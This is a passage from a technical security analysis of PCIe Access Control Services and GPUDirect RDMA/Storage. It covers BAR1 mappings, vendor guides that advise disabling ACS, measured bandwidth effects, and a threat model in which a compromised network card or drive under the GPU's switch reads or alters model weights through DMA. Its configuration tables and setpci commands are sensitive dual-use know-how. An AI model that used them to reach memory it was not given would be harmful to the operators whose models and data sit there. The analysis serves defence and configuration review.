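The same gap affects PASID (process address space ID), which lets one device use the address spaces of several programs at once. Each request carries an address-space tag, but switches ignore the tag when they route the request. Any address that a port claims is therefore missing from all of those address spaces. Linux enables PASID only if request redirect and upstream forwarding are on along the whole path, and in 2025 Jason Gunthorpe proposed patches that would also check the new controls.

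In *Add support for ACS Enhanced Capability*, Wei Wang (2026) proposed that Linux turn on all the new controls by default. The first version, in January, turned on only unclaimed request redirect, which solved the problem Wang had encountered in practice. The second version added the memory target controls at Gunthorpe's request. The eighth version, from May, blocked I/O requests and set both memory target fields to redirect.

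Wang and Gunthorpe differ on what counts as isolation. Wang's check requires unclaimed request redirect at every downstream port of a switch that has the new capability. Gunthorpe's earlier patches did not require it when deciding which devices are isolated, because a switch that rejects a request with an error still keeps it away from other devices. Both skip these checks on older hardware, so Linux still assumes there that request redirect covers the ports' own windows.

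*PCI changes for v7.2* (Helgaas, June 2026) does not list Wang's patches among the changes for that Linux release. Gunthorpe warned in 2025 that existing kernels leave the new controls off, and that a switch that applied those settings would break the isolation Linux expects from request redirect. Gunthorpe therefore recommended that manufacturers wire all the new controls, except I/O request blocking, to follow the request redirect bit.

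## How does GPUDirect open GPU memory to network cards and drives?

ACS settings affect the route of a peer-to-peer request, but the request can reach GPU memory only if a PCIe address maps to that memory. GPUDirect RDMA provides such addresses to network cards and similar devices, and GPUDirect Storage (GDS) provides them to drives and to the cards that connect a server to remote storage. The processor still sets up each transfer, but the data no longer passes through a buffer in host memory.

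### Sending data with and without a host buffer

Without GPUDirect, data sent from GPU memory to another server moves twice inside the machine. The GPU copies it into a temporary "bounce buffer" in host memory, and the network card reads it from there. With GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), the card reads GPU memory directly. RDMA lets network cards move data between the memories of two machines without either machine's processor copying it. The table follows the steps in NVIDIA's manual.

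| Step | Through host memory | With GPUDirect RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | The GPU copies the data into a buffer in host memory | No copy |
| 2. Request | The program passes the host buffer's address and size to a communication library | The program passes the GPU buffer's address and size |
| 3. Pinning | The card's driver calls the Linux kernel, which fixes the buffer's pages in RAM | The card's driver calls the NVIDIA driver, which fixes the pages in GPU memory and maps them into BAR1 |
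| 4. Addresses | The card's driver receives a list of RAM addresses and programs the card with them | The card's driver receives a list of BAR1 addresses and programs the card with them |
| 5. Transfer | The card sends read requests to RAM | The card sends read requests to BAR1 |
| 6. Release | The library eventually unpins the buffer | The same, through the NVIDIA driver |

Pinning matters because the card uses physical addresses. If the operating system moved the buffer during a transfer, the card would read or overwrite whatever took its place.

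A library can support both paths because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, gives host and GPU memory separate ranges of virtual addresses and has a function that reports which kind of memory a pointer refers to. The kernel function that pins host memory doesn't work for GPU memory, and according to the manual, operating systems lack a sufficient way for one driver to share a device's address window with another. The NVIDIA driver therefore has its own functions for pinning and sharing GPU memory, and network card makers add a small amount of code to their drivers to call them.

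Direct access can also cause timing errors. A copy from one GPU buffer to another normally continues in the background after the CUDA call returns, so a network card that starts reading immediately could send old contents. The library prevents this by setting an attribute on the buffer that makes CUDA finish such copies before it returns. When a card writes to GPU memory, a program already running on the GPU may read old, incomplete or out-of-order data. Only a later CUDA call from the CPU guarantees that the GPU's next piece of work has the complete data.

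GPUDirect RDMA doesn't officially support CUDA's unified memory, which moves pages between the host and the GPU as needed. A network card could read a stale copy on the GPU, or CUDA could later overwrite what the card wrote.

### What lies behind BAR1

The GPU's own page tables determine which memory each part of BAR1 maps to. BAR1 can therefore map to any part of GPU memory, and neighbouring BAR1 addresses can map to distant locations in it. The driver usually maps memory in 64 KB pages, so it can expose memory only in multiples of that size.

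In the earlier example, BAR1 starts at 0x2000_0000_0000. Suppose a program pins a 100 KB buffer that begins 40 KB into a page. The buffer ends 140 KB after the start of that page, so the driver must map three pages. The addresses in GPU memory are again invented.

| Addresses in BAR1 | Start of the page in GPU memory |
|---|---|
| 0x2000_4000_0000 to 0x2000_4000_FFFF | 0x3_1A20_0000 |
| 0x2000_4001_0000 to 0x2000_4001_FFFF | 0x0_8C05_0000 |
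| 0x2000_4002_0000 to 0x2000_4002_FFFF | 0x5_0F31_0000 |

The buffer runs from 0x2000_4000_A000 to 0x2000_4002_2FFF. The three pages hold 192 KB, so the mapping also exposes 92 KB that isn't part of the buffer. If the program pins a second buffer that shares one of these pages, the driver can reuse the existing mapping. The page then stays in BAR1 until the program has unpinned both buffers.

BAR1 used to be much smaller than the GPU's memory. In *GPU peer-to-peer techniques applied to a cluster interconnect*, Ammendola, Bernaschi and colleagues (2013) described it as a scarce resource of a few hundred megabytes, because the start-up firmware of the time used 32-bit addresses. They measured how fast a network card they had built could read GPU memory. On NVIDIA's Fermi GPUs, reads through BAR1 reached only 150 MB/s, so they used a separate NVIDIA protocol that reached 1.5 GB/s. On a pre-release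 card from the next generation, Kepler, BAR1 reached 1.6 GB/s, as fast as the separate protocol. NVIDIA introduced GPUDirect RDMA with Kepler.

The smallest BAR1 on Kepler GPUs was 256 MB. The driver reserved 32 MB, leaving 224 MB, or room for 3,584 pages. NVIDIA's manual gives 16 GB or more for some later data-center GPUs but doesn't list sizes by model. An anonymous benchmark report, *How GPUDirect Storage works*, gives 64 GiB for the L40S. Since BAR sizes are powers of two, 64 GiB is the smallest that could cover all 48 GB of the card's memory.

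By the same rule, a window over all 141 GB of an H200 NVL or all 180 GB of a B200 would need 256 GB. The evidence for the H200 NVL is weak. A user's hardware listing in an April 2026 forum post, *Enabling GDS support*, shows a BAR with a current size of 8 GB and supported sizes up to 256 GB. However, the same line also lists sizes in the exabytes, and it isn't clear that it refers to the window NVIDIA calls BAR1. An administrator can check the actual size on a given machine with NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi -q` command, which prints the total, used and free BAR1 space.

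### The software routes for network cards

The NVIDIA driver's own functions are known as nv-p2p, after the header file that declares them. The main one, `nvidia_p2p_get_pages`, takes a GPU address and a length, pins the memory and returns a list of its physical addresses. Makers of any device, such as a video capture card or storage adapter, can call it from a Linux driver.

For InfiniBand and RoCE, the two common kinds of RDMA network, NVIDIA supplies a kernel module called nvidia-peermem. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the module uses the nv-p2p functions to register the GPU with Linux's InfiniBand software, so that network cards can treat GPU memory as a valid source or target. The module relies on PeerDirect, an interface that standard kernels don't include, so administrators have to patch the kernel or install NVIDIA's separate networking package. Mellanox,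 a network card maker that NVIDIA later bought, first wrote the module as nv_peer_mem. An NVIDIA extension, PeerDirect Async, lets a GPU control the network card during time-critical operations with less work for the CPU.

The newer route is dma-buf, a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers. The driver that owns a buffer exports it as a file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. Another driver imports the descriptor and gets addresses for DMA. A CUDA program can request a descriptor for a range of GPU memory and pass it to the network card's driver, so that driver needs no NVIDIA-specific code.

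As of 2026, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* describes nvidia-peermem as "legacy" and recommends dma-buf instead. Ubuntu deprecated nvidia-peermem from kernel 6.8 onwards (*NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths*), although dma-buf isn't available for GPUs of the Volta generation or older. The old module is still in use, and in March 2026 the cloud company Crusoe updated its instructions for enabling it (Kambli (2026), *How-To Enable NVIDIA PeerMem (Legacy RDMA) on CMK Clusters*).

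NVIDIA's deprecation notice for the nv-p2p functions in CUDA 13.0 covers only Tegra, its line of chips for robots, cars and other embedded systems, so it does not affect servers.

### Why mappings outlast transfers

Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, while a network card running at 400 gigabits per second can send 1 MB in about 20 microseconds. If a library pinned and unpinned the buffer for every transfer of that size, setting up the mapping could take 50 times as long as moving the data.

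NVIDIA therefore advises libraries to unpin lazily, leaving a buffer pinned after the transfer because the program will probably use it again. The library keeps a list of pinned regions, known as a registration cache. If the next transfer uses a region in the list, the library can start the transfer without entering the kernel. The library unpins a region, such as the least recently used one, only when the total pinned memory reaches a limit or BAR1 runs out of space.

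A 256 MB window filled up quickly. If the window covers all of the GPU's memory, the only remaining limit is the one in GDS's library, which can pin up to 32 GB of GPU memory under the settings printed in *Enabling GDS support*. A mapping can stay open for as long as the program runs, and a compromised device could use it for that whole time.

A registration cache can also become out of date. If a program frees a buffer and allocates another, CUDA may reuse the same virtual address, even for memory on a different GPU. The old cache entry would then send the card to the wrong memory. Libraries can avoid this by intercepting every CUDA call that allocates or frees memory. They can also compare the ID that CUDA gives each buffer with the one in the cache, but this adds a CUDA call to every use of the buffer, so NVIDIA doesn't recommend it where latency matters.

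When a program frees pinned memory, or exits before the card's driver has unpinned it, the NVIDIA driver has to revoke the mapping:

1. The NVIDIA driver calls a function that the card's driver supplied when it pinned the memory.
2. The card's driver waits for unfinished transfers and removes its references to the pages.
3. The card's driver frees the list of addresses and returns from the function.
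4. The NVIDIA driver removes the pages from BAR1.

The second step depends on the card and its driver. If the card used an old address after the last step, it would access whatever the NVIDIA driver had since placed at that point in BAR1.

Some mappings have no revocation function. Since 2023, drivers have created these persistent mappings with a separate function, `nvidia_p2p_get_pages_persistent`, which NVIDIA introduced while fixing a bug that could crash the kernel when the same memory was revoked and unpinned at the same time. The NVIDIA driver has no way to make the card's driver release a buffer it requested through a persistent mapping.

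### What the driver checks before it maps a buffer

The NVIDIA driver restricts which software can map GPU memory. In the older scheme, a program gets two tokens from CUDA for a given pointer, which together identify one GPU address space. The network card's driver passes them to the NVIDIA driver with its request. The NVIDIA driver makes no further checks, so any software with the right tokens can map memory in that address space. One token is therefore a random 64-bit number, which an attacker has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of guessing.

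CUDA 6.0 made the tokens optional, and NVIDIA now considers them deprecated. The network card's driver passes zeros instead. The NVIDIA driver then maps the buffer only if the calling process owns it, so one program on a shared GPU can't use this interface to map another program's memory.

Both checks happen once, when software requests a mapping and before any data moves. A PCIe request that later arrives at BAR1 carries no token or process number for the GPU to check. Suppose program A has pinned a buffer for the network card, and a drive under the same switch sends a write to one of the buffer's BAR1 addresses. Neither check applies to the drive's write, and with request redirect off, the switch delivers it to the GPU.

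The mapping isn't tied to one device either. `nvidia_p2p_get_pages` takes the tokens, the address range and the revocation function, but not the device that will use the memory. A second function, `nvidia_p2p_dma_map_pages`, does take a device, but it is for platforms where a device's addresses differ from physical addresses, so it adds no restriction under the IOMMU settings that GPUDirect RDMA requires.

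### GPUDirect Storage

Reading a file into GPU memory involves the same extra copy as sending data over a network. Only the DMA engine in the drive, storage controller or network card can avoid this copy, by writing to an address that BAR1 provides. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) explains that the GPU's DMA engine generally can't read from a drive because drives don't expose their memory to other devices. The processor generally can't copy between two devices without a buffer of its own.

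The difficulty lies in the software. A network library can call the card's driver directly, but a file read passes through Linux's file system and storage drivers, which expect addresses in host memory. GDS deals with this through cuFile, a set of functions that resemble the ordinary Linux calls for reading and writing files but accept GPU addresses. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* describes how a read works with nvidia-fs, NVIDIA's kernel module for GDS:

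1. The program calls `cuFileRead` with the file, an offset, a size and a GPU address.
2. The cuFile library determines whether the machine, file system and settings allow a direct transfer.
3. The nvidia-fs module represents the GPU buffer with proxy addresses in host memory and passes them to the Linux file system.
4. The file system works out where the data is stored. This may produce several smaller transfers, for example if the file is spread over several drives.
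5. The storage driver calls nvidia-fs, which identifies the proxy addresses and supplies the GPU's DMA addresses instead.
6. The storage driver programs the drive or network card, which writes the data to BAR1. No device reads or writes the proxy addresses.

A local NVMe drive writes to the GPU itself. With remote storage, the network card writes the data as it arrives from the storage server. Some remote systems handle the transfer outside the kernel. For these, the cuFile library gives the storage vendor's software the RDMA key for the GPU buffer, a number that lets the storage server access that buffer through the card. Because the card checks the key, the check protects the buffer from other machines but not from the card. NVIDIA lists support from DDN, Dell, IBM, NetApp, VAST, WekaFS and others. A related library, cuObject, does the same for object storage, which stores data as named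 objects instead of files. NVIDIA (2026) released version 1.4.0 of the cuObject client on November 4.

A direct transfer doesn't need a PCIe switch, because the data can pass through the processor without being stored in host memory. In *How GPUDirect Storage works*, data from NVMe drives goes through the root complex of an AMD processor to an L40S GPU without entering RAM. This setup also requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode.

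If the network card and the target GPU are under different root ports, a feature called dynamic routing can send the data through another GPU. The card writes to a temporary buffer on a GPU under its own root port, and the data then goes to the target GPU over NVLink if possible. NVIDIA turns this feature off by default.

If a transfer is larger than BAR1, the cuFile library splits it into pieces and copies them through a smaller buffer in GPU memory. If the nvidia-fs module is missing or the file system doesn't support GDS, the library can fall back to ordinary file calls and a bounce buffer in host memory, so calling cuFile doesn't guarantee a direct path.

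In an example from NVIDIA (2025), two 4 KB writes from a GPU to a file took an average of 14 microseconds each with GDS and 40 through the processor. Because the writes are so small, the difference is mostly the time needed to set up the extra copy. Overall throughput was almost the same in both runs.

### Linux's own route to the drives

Since CUDA 12.8, GDS can use Linux's own support for peer-to-peer DMA instead of nvidia-fs for local NVMe drives and for remote ones that NVIDIA's networking software presents as local. Linux normally keeps a small record, a `struct page`, for every page of RAM, which file systems use to refer to memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the peer-to-peer code can create the same kind of record for memory behind a device's window. A GPU buffer can then pass through the file system without proxy addresses or a patched NVMe driver.

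NVIDIA requires an x86-64 machine, its open-source GPU driver in version 570 or later, and a Linux distribution that supports the feature, such as Ubuntu with kernel 6.2 or later. The route doesn't yet work with RAID 0, which spreads data over several drives, or with several paths to one NVMe drive, unless the administrator applies a patch. Other remote file systems still need nvidia-fs. Linux forbids long-term pinning of these pages, so this route suits individual file reads and writes but not the long-lived registrations that RDMA libraries keep.

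This route also needs a driver setting named `RMForceStaticBar1`. The user kmodukuri, apparently an NVIDIA employee, confirms this in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How to Configure and force GDS to use nvidia-fs path instead P2PDMA* but doesn't explain what the setting does. Its name suggests a fixed mapping between BAR1 and GPU memory. That would fit the way Linux uses the records, because each record stands for one fixed address in the window, and that address should keep leading to the same GPU memory.

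If so, a driver with this setting could map all of the GPU's memory into BAR1 from the start, provided the window is large enough. Every model weight on the GPU would then have a PCIe address even if no program had pinned it, and pinning would no longer limit what BAR1 exposes.

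## Why do vendors advise disabling ACS, and how much speed is at stake?

GPUDirect removes the copy through host memory, but if a switch port has request redirect on, the data still travels up to the processor and back down. In published tests on bare-metal machines, where one operating system runs directly on the hardware, that detour slowed a network card by about 30% to 80%. On some machines the transfers fail. NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei therefore tell administrators to turn ACS off on AI servers, although NVIDIA and AMD make an exception for virtual machines.

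### What the vendors recommend

NCCL is the NVIDIA library that AI programs use to exchange data between GPUs. As of June 2026, *GPU troubleshooting*, part of the NCCL guide, advises administrators of bare-metal servers to turn off ACS on PCIe switches, because sending peer-to-peer traffic to the root complex can slow it considerably or even make a program hang. The cause can be hard to spot because `nvidia-smi topo -p2p p`, the command that prints which pairs of GPUs can reach each other over PCIe, may print "OK" for a pair even though ACS is disrupting their transfers.

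NVIDIA's command for turning off ACS at one port is `setpci -s 03:00.0 ECAP_ACS+0x6.w=0000`. The `setpci` program writes directly to a device's configuration registers. `03:00.0` is the port's bus, device and function number, and `ECAP_ACS+0x6` is the control register, six bytes after the start of the ACS registers. The `.w` selects a 16-bit word, and `0000` clears every bit in it. Administrators have to repeat the command after every reboot.

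NVIDIA also supplies a script that runs the command on every PCIe device with ACS in the machine. The written advice concerns switches, but the script also clears the controls on root ports and multi-function cards.

Writing `0000` does more than restore the direct route. It also turns off source validation, which has no effect on the route.

The usual test for ACS has a related flaw. NVIDIA and AMD both tell administrators to look for `SrcValid+` in the output of `lspci`, a program that lists PCIe devices, but this flag shows whether source validation is on, not whether request redirect is. In a sample from AMD's *Troubleshooting common GPU cluster networking issues*, two devices show `SrcValid+`. AMD treats both as still having ACS enabled, even though their redirect and forwarding controls are already off and they wouldn't send peer-to-peer requests on a detour.

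As of July 2026, AMD's guide recommends turning ACS off on bare-metal servers with Instinct accelerators and putting the IOMMU in pass-through mode. AMD warns that the option in a server's BIOS (its start-up firmware) often turns ACS off on only some devices, so it prefers a script like NVIDIA's. AMD's setup steps for a single server include running that script after every reboot. AMD's *RDMA and RCCL Benchmarking* adds that administrators can turn ACS off permanently in the BIOS if they don't need virtualization. RCCL is AMD's counterpart to NCCL.

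NVIDIA has given similar advice for GPUDirect Storage (GDS) since version 1.0.0. NVIDIA (2021) recommended turning ACS off for the best performance, as it did in older release notes, and reported that GDS worked best with the IOMMU off. It supported pass-through mode on certain platforms, such as its DGX A100 and DGX-2 servers, but didn't guarantee that GDS would work with a translating IOMMU.

As of September 2026, NVIDIA's *Benchmarking and Configuration Guide* still recommends disabling ACS for GDS and disabling the IOMMU on most systems. The IOMMU can stay on in machines based on Grace Hopper, which combines an NVIDIA processor and GPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* has a separate section on ACS for Grace Blackwell systems with ConnectX-8 cards.

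The most drastic advice comes from Huawei's *[P2P Bandwidth] Low Cross-Ring PIX Bandwidth Due to ACS Triggered by IOMMU*, which covers slow transfers between two Ascend accelerators through a PCIe switch. Huawei advises administrators to clear the ACS controls with `setpci` and, if transfers are still slow, to remove the pass-through setting and turn the IOMMU off. It suspects the Linux IOMMU code, which requests ACS during start-up. That would explain why the controls come back at each boot, but not why transfers would stay slow after the controls are cleared. Turning the IOMMU off also disables the interrupt remapping that pass-through mode keeps.

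The table compares the current advice for bare-metal servers and what each vendor tells readers about isolation.

| Guide | ACS | IOMMU | What readers learn about isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, NCCL (June 2026) | Off on PCIe switches | Turning it off in the BIOS also turns ACS off on some systems | Nothing |
| NVIDIA, GPUDirect RDMA (release of 21 May 2026) | Not covered under supported systems | Off or pass-through | Nothing in connection with this setting |
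| NVIDIA, GDS (September 2026) | Off for best performance | Off on most systems | ACS is a security feature for peer-to-peer requests |
| AMD, Instinct (July 2026) | Off | Pass-through | ACS enforces isolation between PCIe devices |
| Huawei, Ascend (MindCluster 7.3.0) | Off | Off if clearing ACS doesn't help | ACS prevents the risks of peer-to-peer access |

Three of the five guides therefore identify ACS as a protection, but none of the three explains what a device can reach once ACS is off or advises administrators to consider which devices they trust.

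### How redirection loads the uplink

The uplink is the link between a switch's upstream port and the root port. When a network card writes to a GPU under the same switch with redirect off, the data crosses two links, card to switch and switch to GPU. With redirect on, it also goes up the uplink and back down. PCIe links carry data in both directions at once, and a redirected stream uses the uplink's capacity in both.

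A lane of fifth-generation PCIe (Gen5) transfers 32 billion bits per second, and its encoding carries 128 bits of data in every 130. A link with 16 lanes can therefore carry 32 × 16 × 128/130 ≈ 504 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or about 63 gigabytes per second (GB/s), in each direction. Packet headers take up a few percent of this. A 400 Gb/s network card needs 50 GB/s, which gives the following results:

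| Traffic with redirect on | Load on the uplink in each direction | On a 63 GB/s uplink |
|---|---|---|
| One card receives at full speed | 50 GB/s | Fits |
| Two cards receive at full speed | 100 GB/s | Each card gets at most about 31 GB/s, or 250 Gb/s |
| One card sends and receives at full speed | 100 GB/s | Doesn't fit unless the reads allow relaxed ordering |

The last row results from completion redirect, which Linux turns on by default. A card receives the data it will send in read completions, so that data takes the detour too. This case is common because GPUs in different servers often exchange results in both directions at once during training. Copies between host memory and the GPUs use the same uplink, which leaves less bandwidth for redirected streams.

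With redirect off, none of the peer-to-peer data in the table would use the uplink, and the two cards could each run at 400 Gb/s.

The arithmetic also explains a symptom that Huawei describes, in which two accelerators transfer data almost as fast in one direction as in both directions combined. On a direct path, a two-way transfer should be about twice as fast as a one-way transfer, because each direction of a link has its own capacity. On a redirected path, both streams go up and down the same uplink, so their combined speed can't exceed the uplink's capacity in one direction, which is also the limit for a single stream.

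### What the tests measured

In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a talk to kernel developers at the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, Yan reported tests on servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, ConnectX-7 network cards and a PEX890xx PCIe switch. Yan used the GPU memory option of `ib_write_bw`, a test program that sends data between network cards as fast as it can.

In *GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum describes running the same program on two identical workstations, each with a Tesla T4 GPU and a BlueField-2 network card under one switch. The network driver was a 2025 release (25.07), but the hardware was older, with Gen3 links and a 100 Gb/s card.

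| Setup, with the card and GPU under one switch | ACS on | ACS off |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and ConnectX-7, bare metal | about 85 Gb/s | about 390 Gb/s |
| The same servers' virtual machines | about 85 Gb/s | about 85 Gb/s |
| Bare metal, from a second set of results by Yan | about 85 Gb/s | about 120 Gb/s |
| T4 and BlueField-2, bare metal | about 38 Gb/s | about 92 Gb/s |

Turning ACS off made the transfer more than four times as fast in the first setup but made no difference in the virtual machine. The card in the virtual machine uses the guest's addresses, which normally don't match the GPU's window on the host, so the switch sends the requests upstream whatever its ACS settings are. Turning ATS on let the card send translated addresses, so the virtual machine also reached about 390 Gb/s.

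Yan doesn't label the second set of results, but the slides compare Dell and SMC (probably Supermicro) servers, so the two sets may come from different makes. In the second set, a card and a GPU under the same switch reached only 120 Gb/s with ACS off, although cards and GPUs under different switches reached about 250 Gb/s. Something other than ACS must have slowed the direct path, so clearing the ACS bits doesn't guarantee full speed.

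The forum user had ruled out several other causes before looking at ACS. Both devices had full 16-lane links, and the network card reached about 96 Gb/s when the data came from host memory. The BIOS had enabled ACS on the switch's downstream ports by default. After the user cleared the controls with `setpci`, the speed immediately rose from about 38 to 92 Gb/s.

The effect on a whole training job depends on how much of its time goes to communication. If each GPU computes for one second and then sends 10 GB to another server, the transfer takes about 0.2 seconds at 390 Gb/s and about 0.9 seconds at 85 Gb/s. Each step would then take about 60% longer with ACS on. The loss is smaller if the program can compute and communicate at the same time.

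### Why the uplink alone doesn't explain the drop

Uplink bandwidth should not have limited any of these tests, because each appears to have used one card and one GPU. A single 400 Gb/s stream fits on a Gen5 uplink with 16 lanes, but Yan measured less than a quarter of that speed. The workstation's Gen3 uplink, if it also had 16 lanes, could carry about 126 Gb/s each way, enough for a 100 Gb/s card, but the card reached only 38 Gb/s.

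The forum user blamed DMI, the link between an Intel processor and its chipset, and put its capacity at roughly four Gen3 lanes. Four such lanes carry about 31.5 Gb/s, less than the measured 38 Gb/s, so DMI can't have carried all of the traffic. The redirected requests also didn't have to cross DMI, since they go to the root complex in the processor itself.

The root complex seems a more likely bottleneck. PCIe doesn't require it to forward traffic between devices at any particular speed, and processors differ widely. According to NVIDIA, a path that contains only PCIe switches gives the best performance. A path through one processor works but is slower, and some processors severely limit read speeds. A path that crosses the link between two processors may be extremely slow or unreliable. NVIDIA attributes such problems mostly to chipset bugs.

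Slow reads would affect `ib_write_bw`, even though it tests RDMA writes. In an RDMA write, the sending machine's card reads the data from GPU memory and the receiving machine's card writes it to GPU memory. If both ends use a GPU, the slower of these two steps limits the result, and that may be the read.

Delay also slows reads, because a card can have only a limited number in progress. Its read speed can't exceed the amount of data in progress divided by the time each read takes. AMD's tuning commands for a Mellanox card set the limit to 44 reads, which is about 22.5 KB in progress if each read is 512 bytes. If each read takes one microsecond, the card can reach at most 22.5 GB/s, or 180 Gb/s. If the detour doubles that time, the maximum speed halves, even on an idle link. Reads of 4,096 bytes raise both maximum speeds eightfold, which is one reason AMD recommends the largest read size.

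Passing through the root complex doesn't always slow transfers this much. With ACS off, Yan measured about 255 Gb/s between a card and a GPU attached to the same processor but not under the same switch. If they were under different root ports, those requests also went through the root complex, yet they were three times as fast as the redirected ones. One difference is that a redirected request has to leave through the root port it arrived on, which some root complexes don't support. Yan doesn't explain the 85 Gb/s, and the available results don't separate the effect of that turn from the effects of address translation or slow reads.

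A translating IOMMU can add further delay when it has to look up an address in its page tables. Pass-through mode avoids this lookup, but the request still takes the longer route.

If the root complex discards redirected requests, as in a case the engineer Yu reported in 2018, the transfer fails instead of slowing down. That may be why NVIDIA and AMD both list ACS among the causes of program hangs. On such a machine, GPUDirect between devices under one switch works only if ACS redirect is turned off.

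### Where the advice is reasonable and what it assumes

GPUDirect RDMA requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode. If an operator leaves ACS on, peer-to-peer transfers still take the slower route through the root complex, but without the address check that justifies it.

Linux produces this combination by default when an administrator selects pass-through mode. Turning off the IOMMU doesn't always avoid it, because the firmware may have enabled ACS. In *Enabling GDS support*, an April 2026 forum post about a server with H200 NVL GPUs, NVIDIA's checking tool reports the IOMMU as disabled but ACS as enabled on several switches.

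The remaining benefits of ACS in these modes are small. Source validation matters less when the IOMMU isn't applying separate permissions, and GPUDirect fails if the root complex discards redirected requests.

Disabling ACS therefore makes sense on a server that one organisation uses without virtual machines and with hardware it trusts. That organisation controls both the network card's software and the data in GPU memory. An attacker who gains control of the operating system can normally reach the GPU through its driver, whatever the ACS settings. On such a server, ACS mainly guards against a device that is faulty or whose firmware an attacker has taken over.

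That last condition is easy to overlook because the vendors make virtualization the main test of whether to keep ACS on. A server without virtual machines can still contain a network card with vulnerable firmware. Cloud companies also rent whole bare-metal servers to one customer at a time, and a device that one customer tampers with could stay compromised for the next unless the company checks or restores its firmware.

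The scripts extend this trust to the whole machine. The speed gain comes from clearing the ACS controls on the ports between the GPUs and the network cards or drives that exchange data with them, but the scripts also clear the controls above every other device, including those that never take part in GPUDirect transfers.

Most of these guides focus on speed because they are for administrators who are diagnosing a slow transfer or running a benchmark. AMD recommends turning ACS off specifically for performance testing. An administrator who copies the settings from a test to a production server may not realise that they also affect security.

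Some production servers would gain little from disabling ACS. If a model fits on one server, its GPUs can exchange data over NVLink or XGMI, and the network mostly carries prompts and answers. Even if 10,000 users each received 100 tokens (word fragments) per second at about four bytes per token, the answers would need only 4 MB/s. Disabling ACS could speed up loading the weights from drives, but loading happens mainly when the model starts. Training or running a model across several servers is different, because the GPUs depend on the network cards throughout.

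## What could a compromised network card or drive do to model weights?

On a server set up as most vendor guides advise, a compromised network card or drive could read and change any GPU memory that BAR1 exposes, and usually all host memory. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an attack on a neighbouring GPU. But the route works, since every GPUDirect transfer below a shared switch uses it.

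### The attacker's position

The attacker controls the firmware (built-in software) of one device under the same switch as the GPU. The device may be a network card, an NVMe drive or a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. The attacker has no access to the server's operating system or the software running on the GPU. Some devices may limit which requests their firmware can send, but in the worst case the firmware can send requests to any address.

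*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. It includes network cards, GPUs and storage controllers among the components at risk. Firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges, so an altered version can bypass many security controls and remain after the operating system is reinstalled.

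An earlier customer of a rented server or someone in the supply chain could have altered the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that governments and other attackers could plant backdoors in servers and network equipment before delivery, and that the rush for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

Some researchers already treat peripherals as a route to model theft. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for protecting language models on users' own devices, assumes that an attacker may steal the parameters through malicious DMA requests from peripherals. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) studies theft from rented servers by other hosts or virtual machines, other customers' GPUs on the same fabric, and people with physical access to the hardware. Its threat model doesn't include a network card or drive under the GPU's switch.

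### What each combination of settings leaves open

In the table, "on" means that the four ACS controls Linux enables by default are on at every port above the device. The GPU column covers only memory that BAR1 exposes, and the table assumes that ATS is off.

| ACS | IOMMU | Can the device reach GPU memory? | Can the device reach host memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Yes, through the switch | Yes, all of it |
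| Off | Pass-through | Yes, through the switch | Yes, all of it |
| Off | Translating | Yes, through the switch | Only pages that software has mapped for it |
| On | Off | Yes, if the root complex sends the request back down | Yes, all of it |
| On | Pass-through | Yes, if the root complex sends the request back down | Yes, all of it |
| On | Translating | Only pages that software has mapped for it | Only pages that software has mapped for it |

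Request redirect does little to confine a compromised device unless the IOMMU translates addresses. Without translation, the device can still reach the GPU directly unless the root complex discards redirected requests. Even if it does discard them, the device can write to the operating system's memory, and an attacker who takes over the operating system this way can read GPU memory through the GPU's driver.

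A translating IOMMU with ACS off protects host memory but not a peer device's memory. The card's requests to the GPU never reach the IOMMU, so an administrator could see that the IOMMU is on, find no faults in the log and wrongly conclude that the card has made no unauthorized accesses.

*Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) describes a similar limit for programs that run on a GPU. The IOMMU can restrict the GPU's access to host memory, but the GPU reaches its own memory without going through the IOMMU. The GPU therefore needs its own hardware to keep programs apart.

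With a translating IOMMU and ACS off, the card can reach only the GPUs below its own root port. If a model's weights are spread evenly over eight GPUs and two of those are below the card's root port, the card can reach at most a quarter of the weights. The cards that serve the GPUs are often the same product, though, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise the rest.

Only the configuration in the last row restricts access to both kinds of memory, and it conflicts with the IOMMU settings that NVIDIA requires for GPUDirect RDMA. Yan's virtual machines did run GPUDirect RDMA with a translating IOMMU, but they needed ATS to reach full speed.

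ATS weakens the protection in the last row against this attacker, because a compromised card can mark invented addresses as already translated. If translation blocking is off at the port and the IOMMU accepts translated requests from the card, the card can again reach all of host memory and any GPU memory that BAR1 exposes.

Many AI servers probably fall into the first two rows. Hedgehog's *PCIe Access Control Services (ACS)*, a glossary entry from a networking company, describes both ACS and the IOMMU as typically disabled in AI clusters. This matches most of the vendor guides, but the entry gives no figures. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is disabled by default in the BIOS.

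### How much of a model BAR1 exposes

The share of the weights at risk depends on what the NVIDIA driver has mapped into BAR1, which normally depends on what programs register for GPUDirect.

A program that runs a model on a single server doesn't need to register the weights with a network card. In training across servers, GPUs mainly exchange gradients, the adjustments that each GPU calculates for the weights, and the buffers for these don't have to contain the weights themselves. A program that copies a newly trained model to other servers does have to expose the weights to the card, either where they are stored or piece by piece in a transfer buffer.

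Loading weights with GPUDirect Storage exposes them in a similar way. The drive writes either to the weights' final location, which must be mapped into BAR1 during the transfer, or to the cuFile library's smaller buffer. Using the buffer exposes less memory at once, but the whole model still passes through it.

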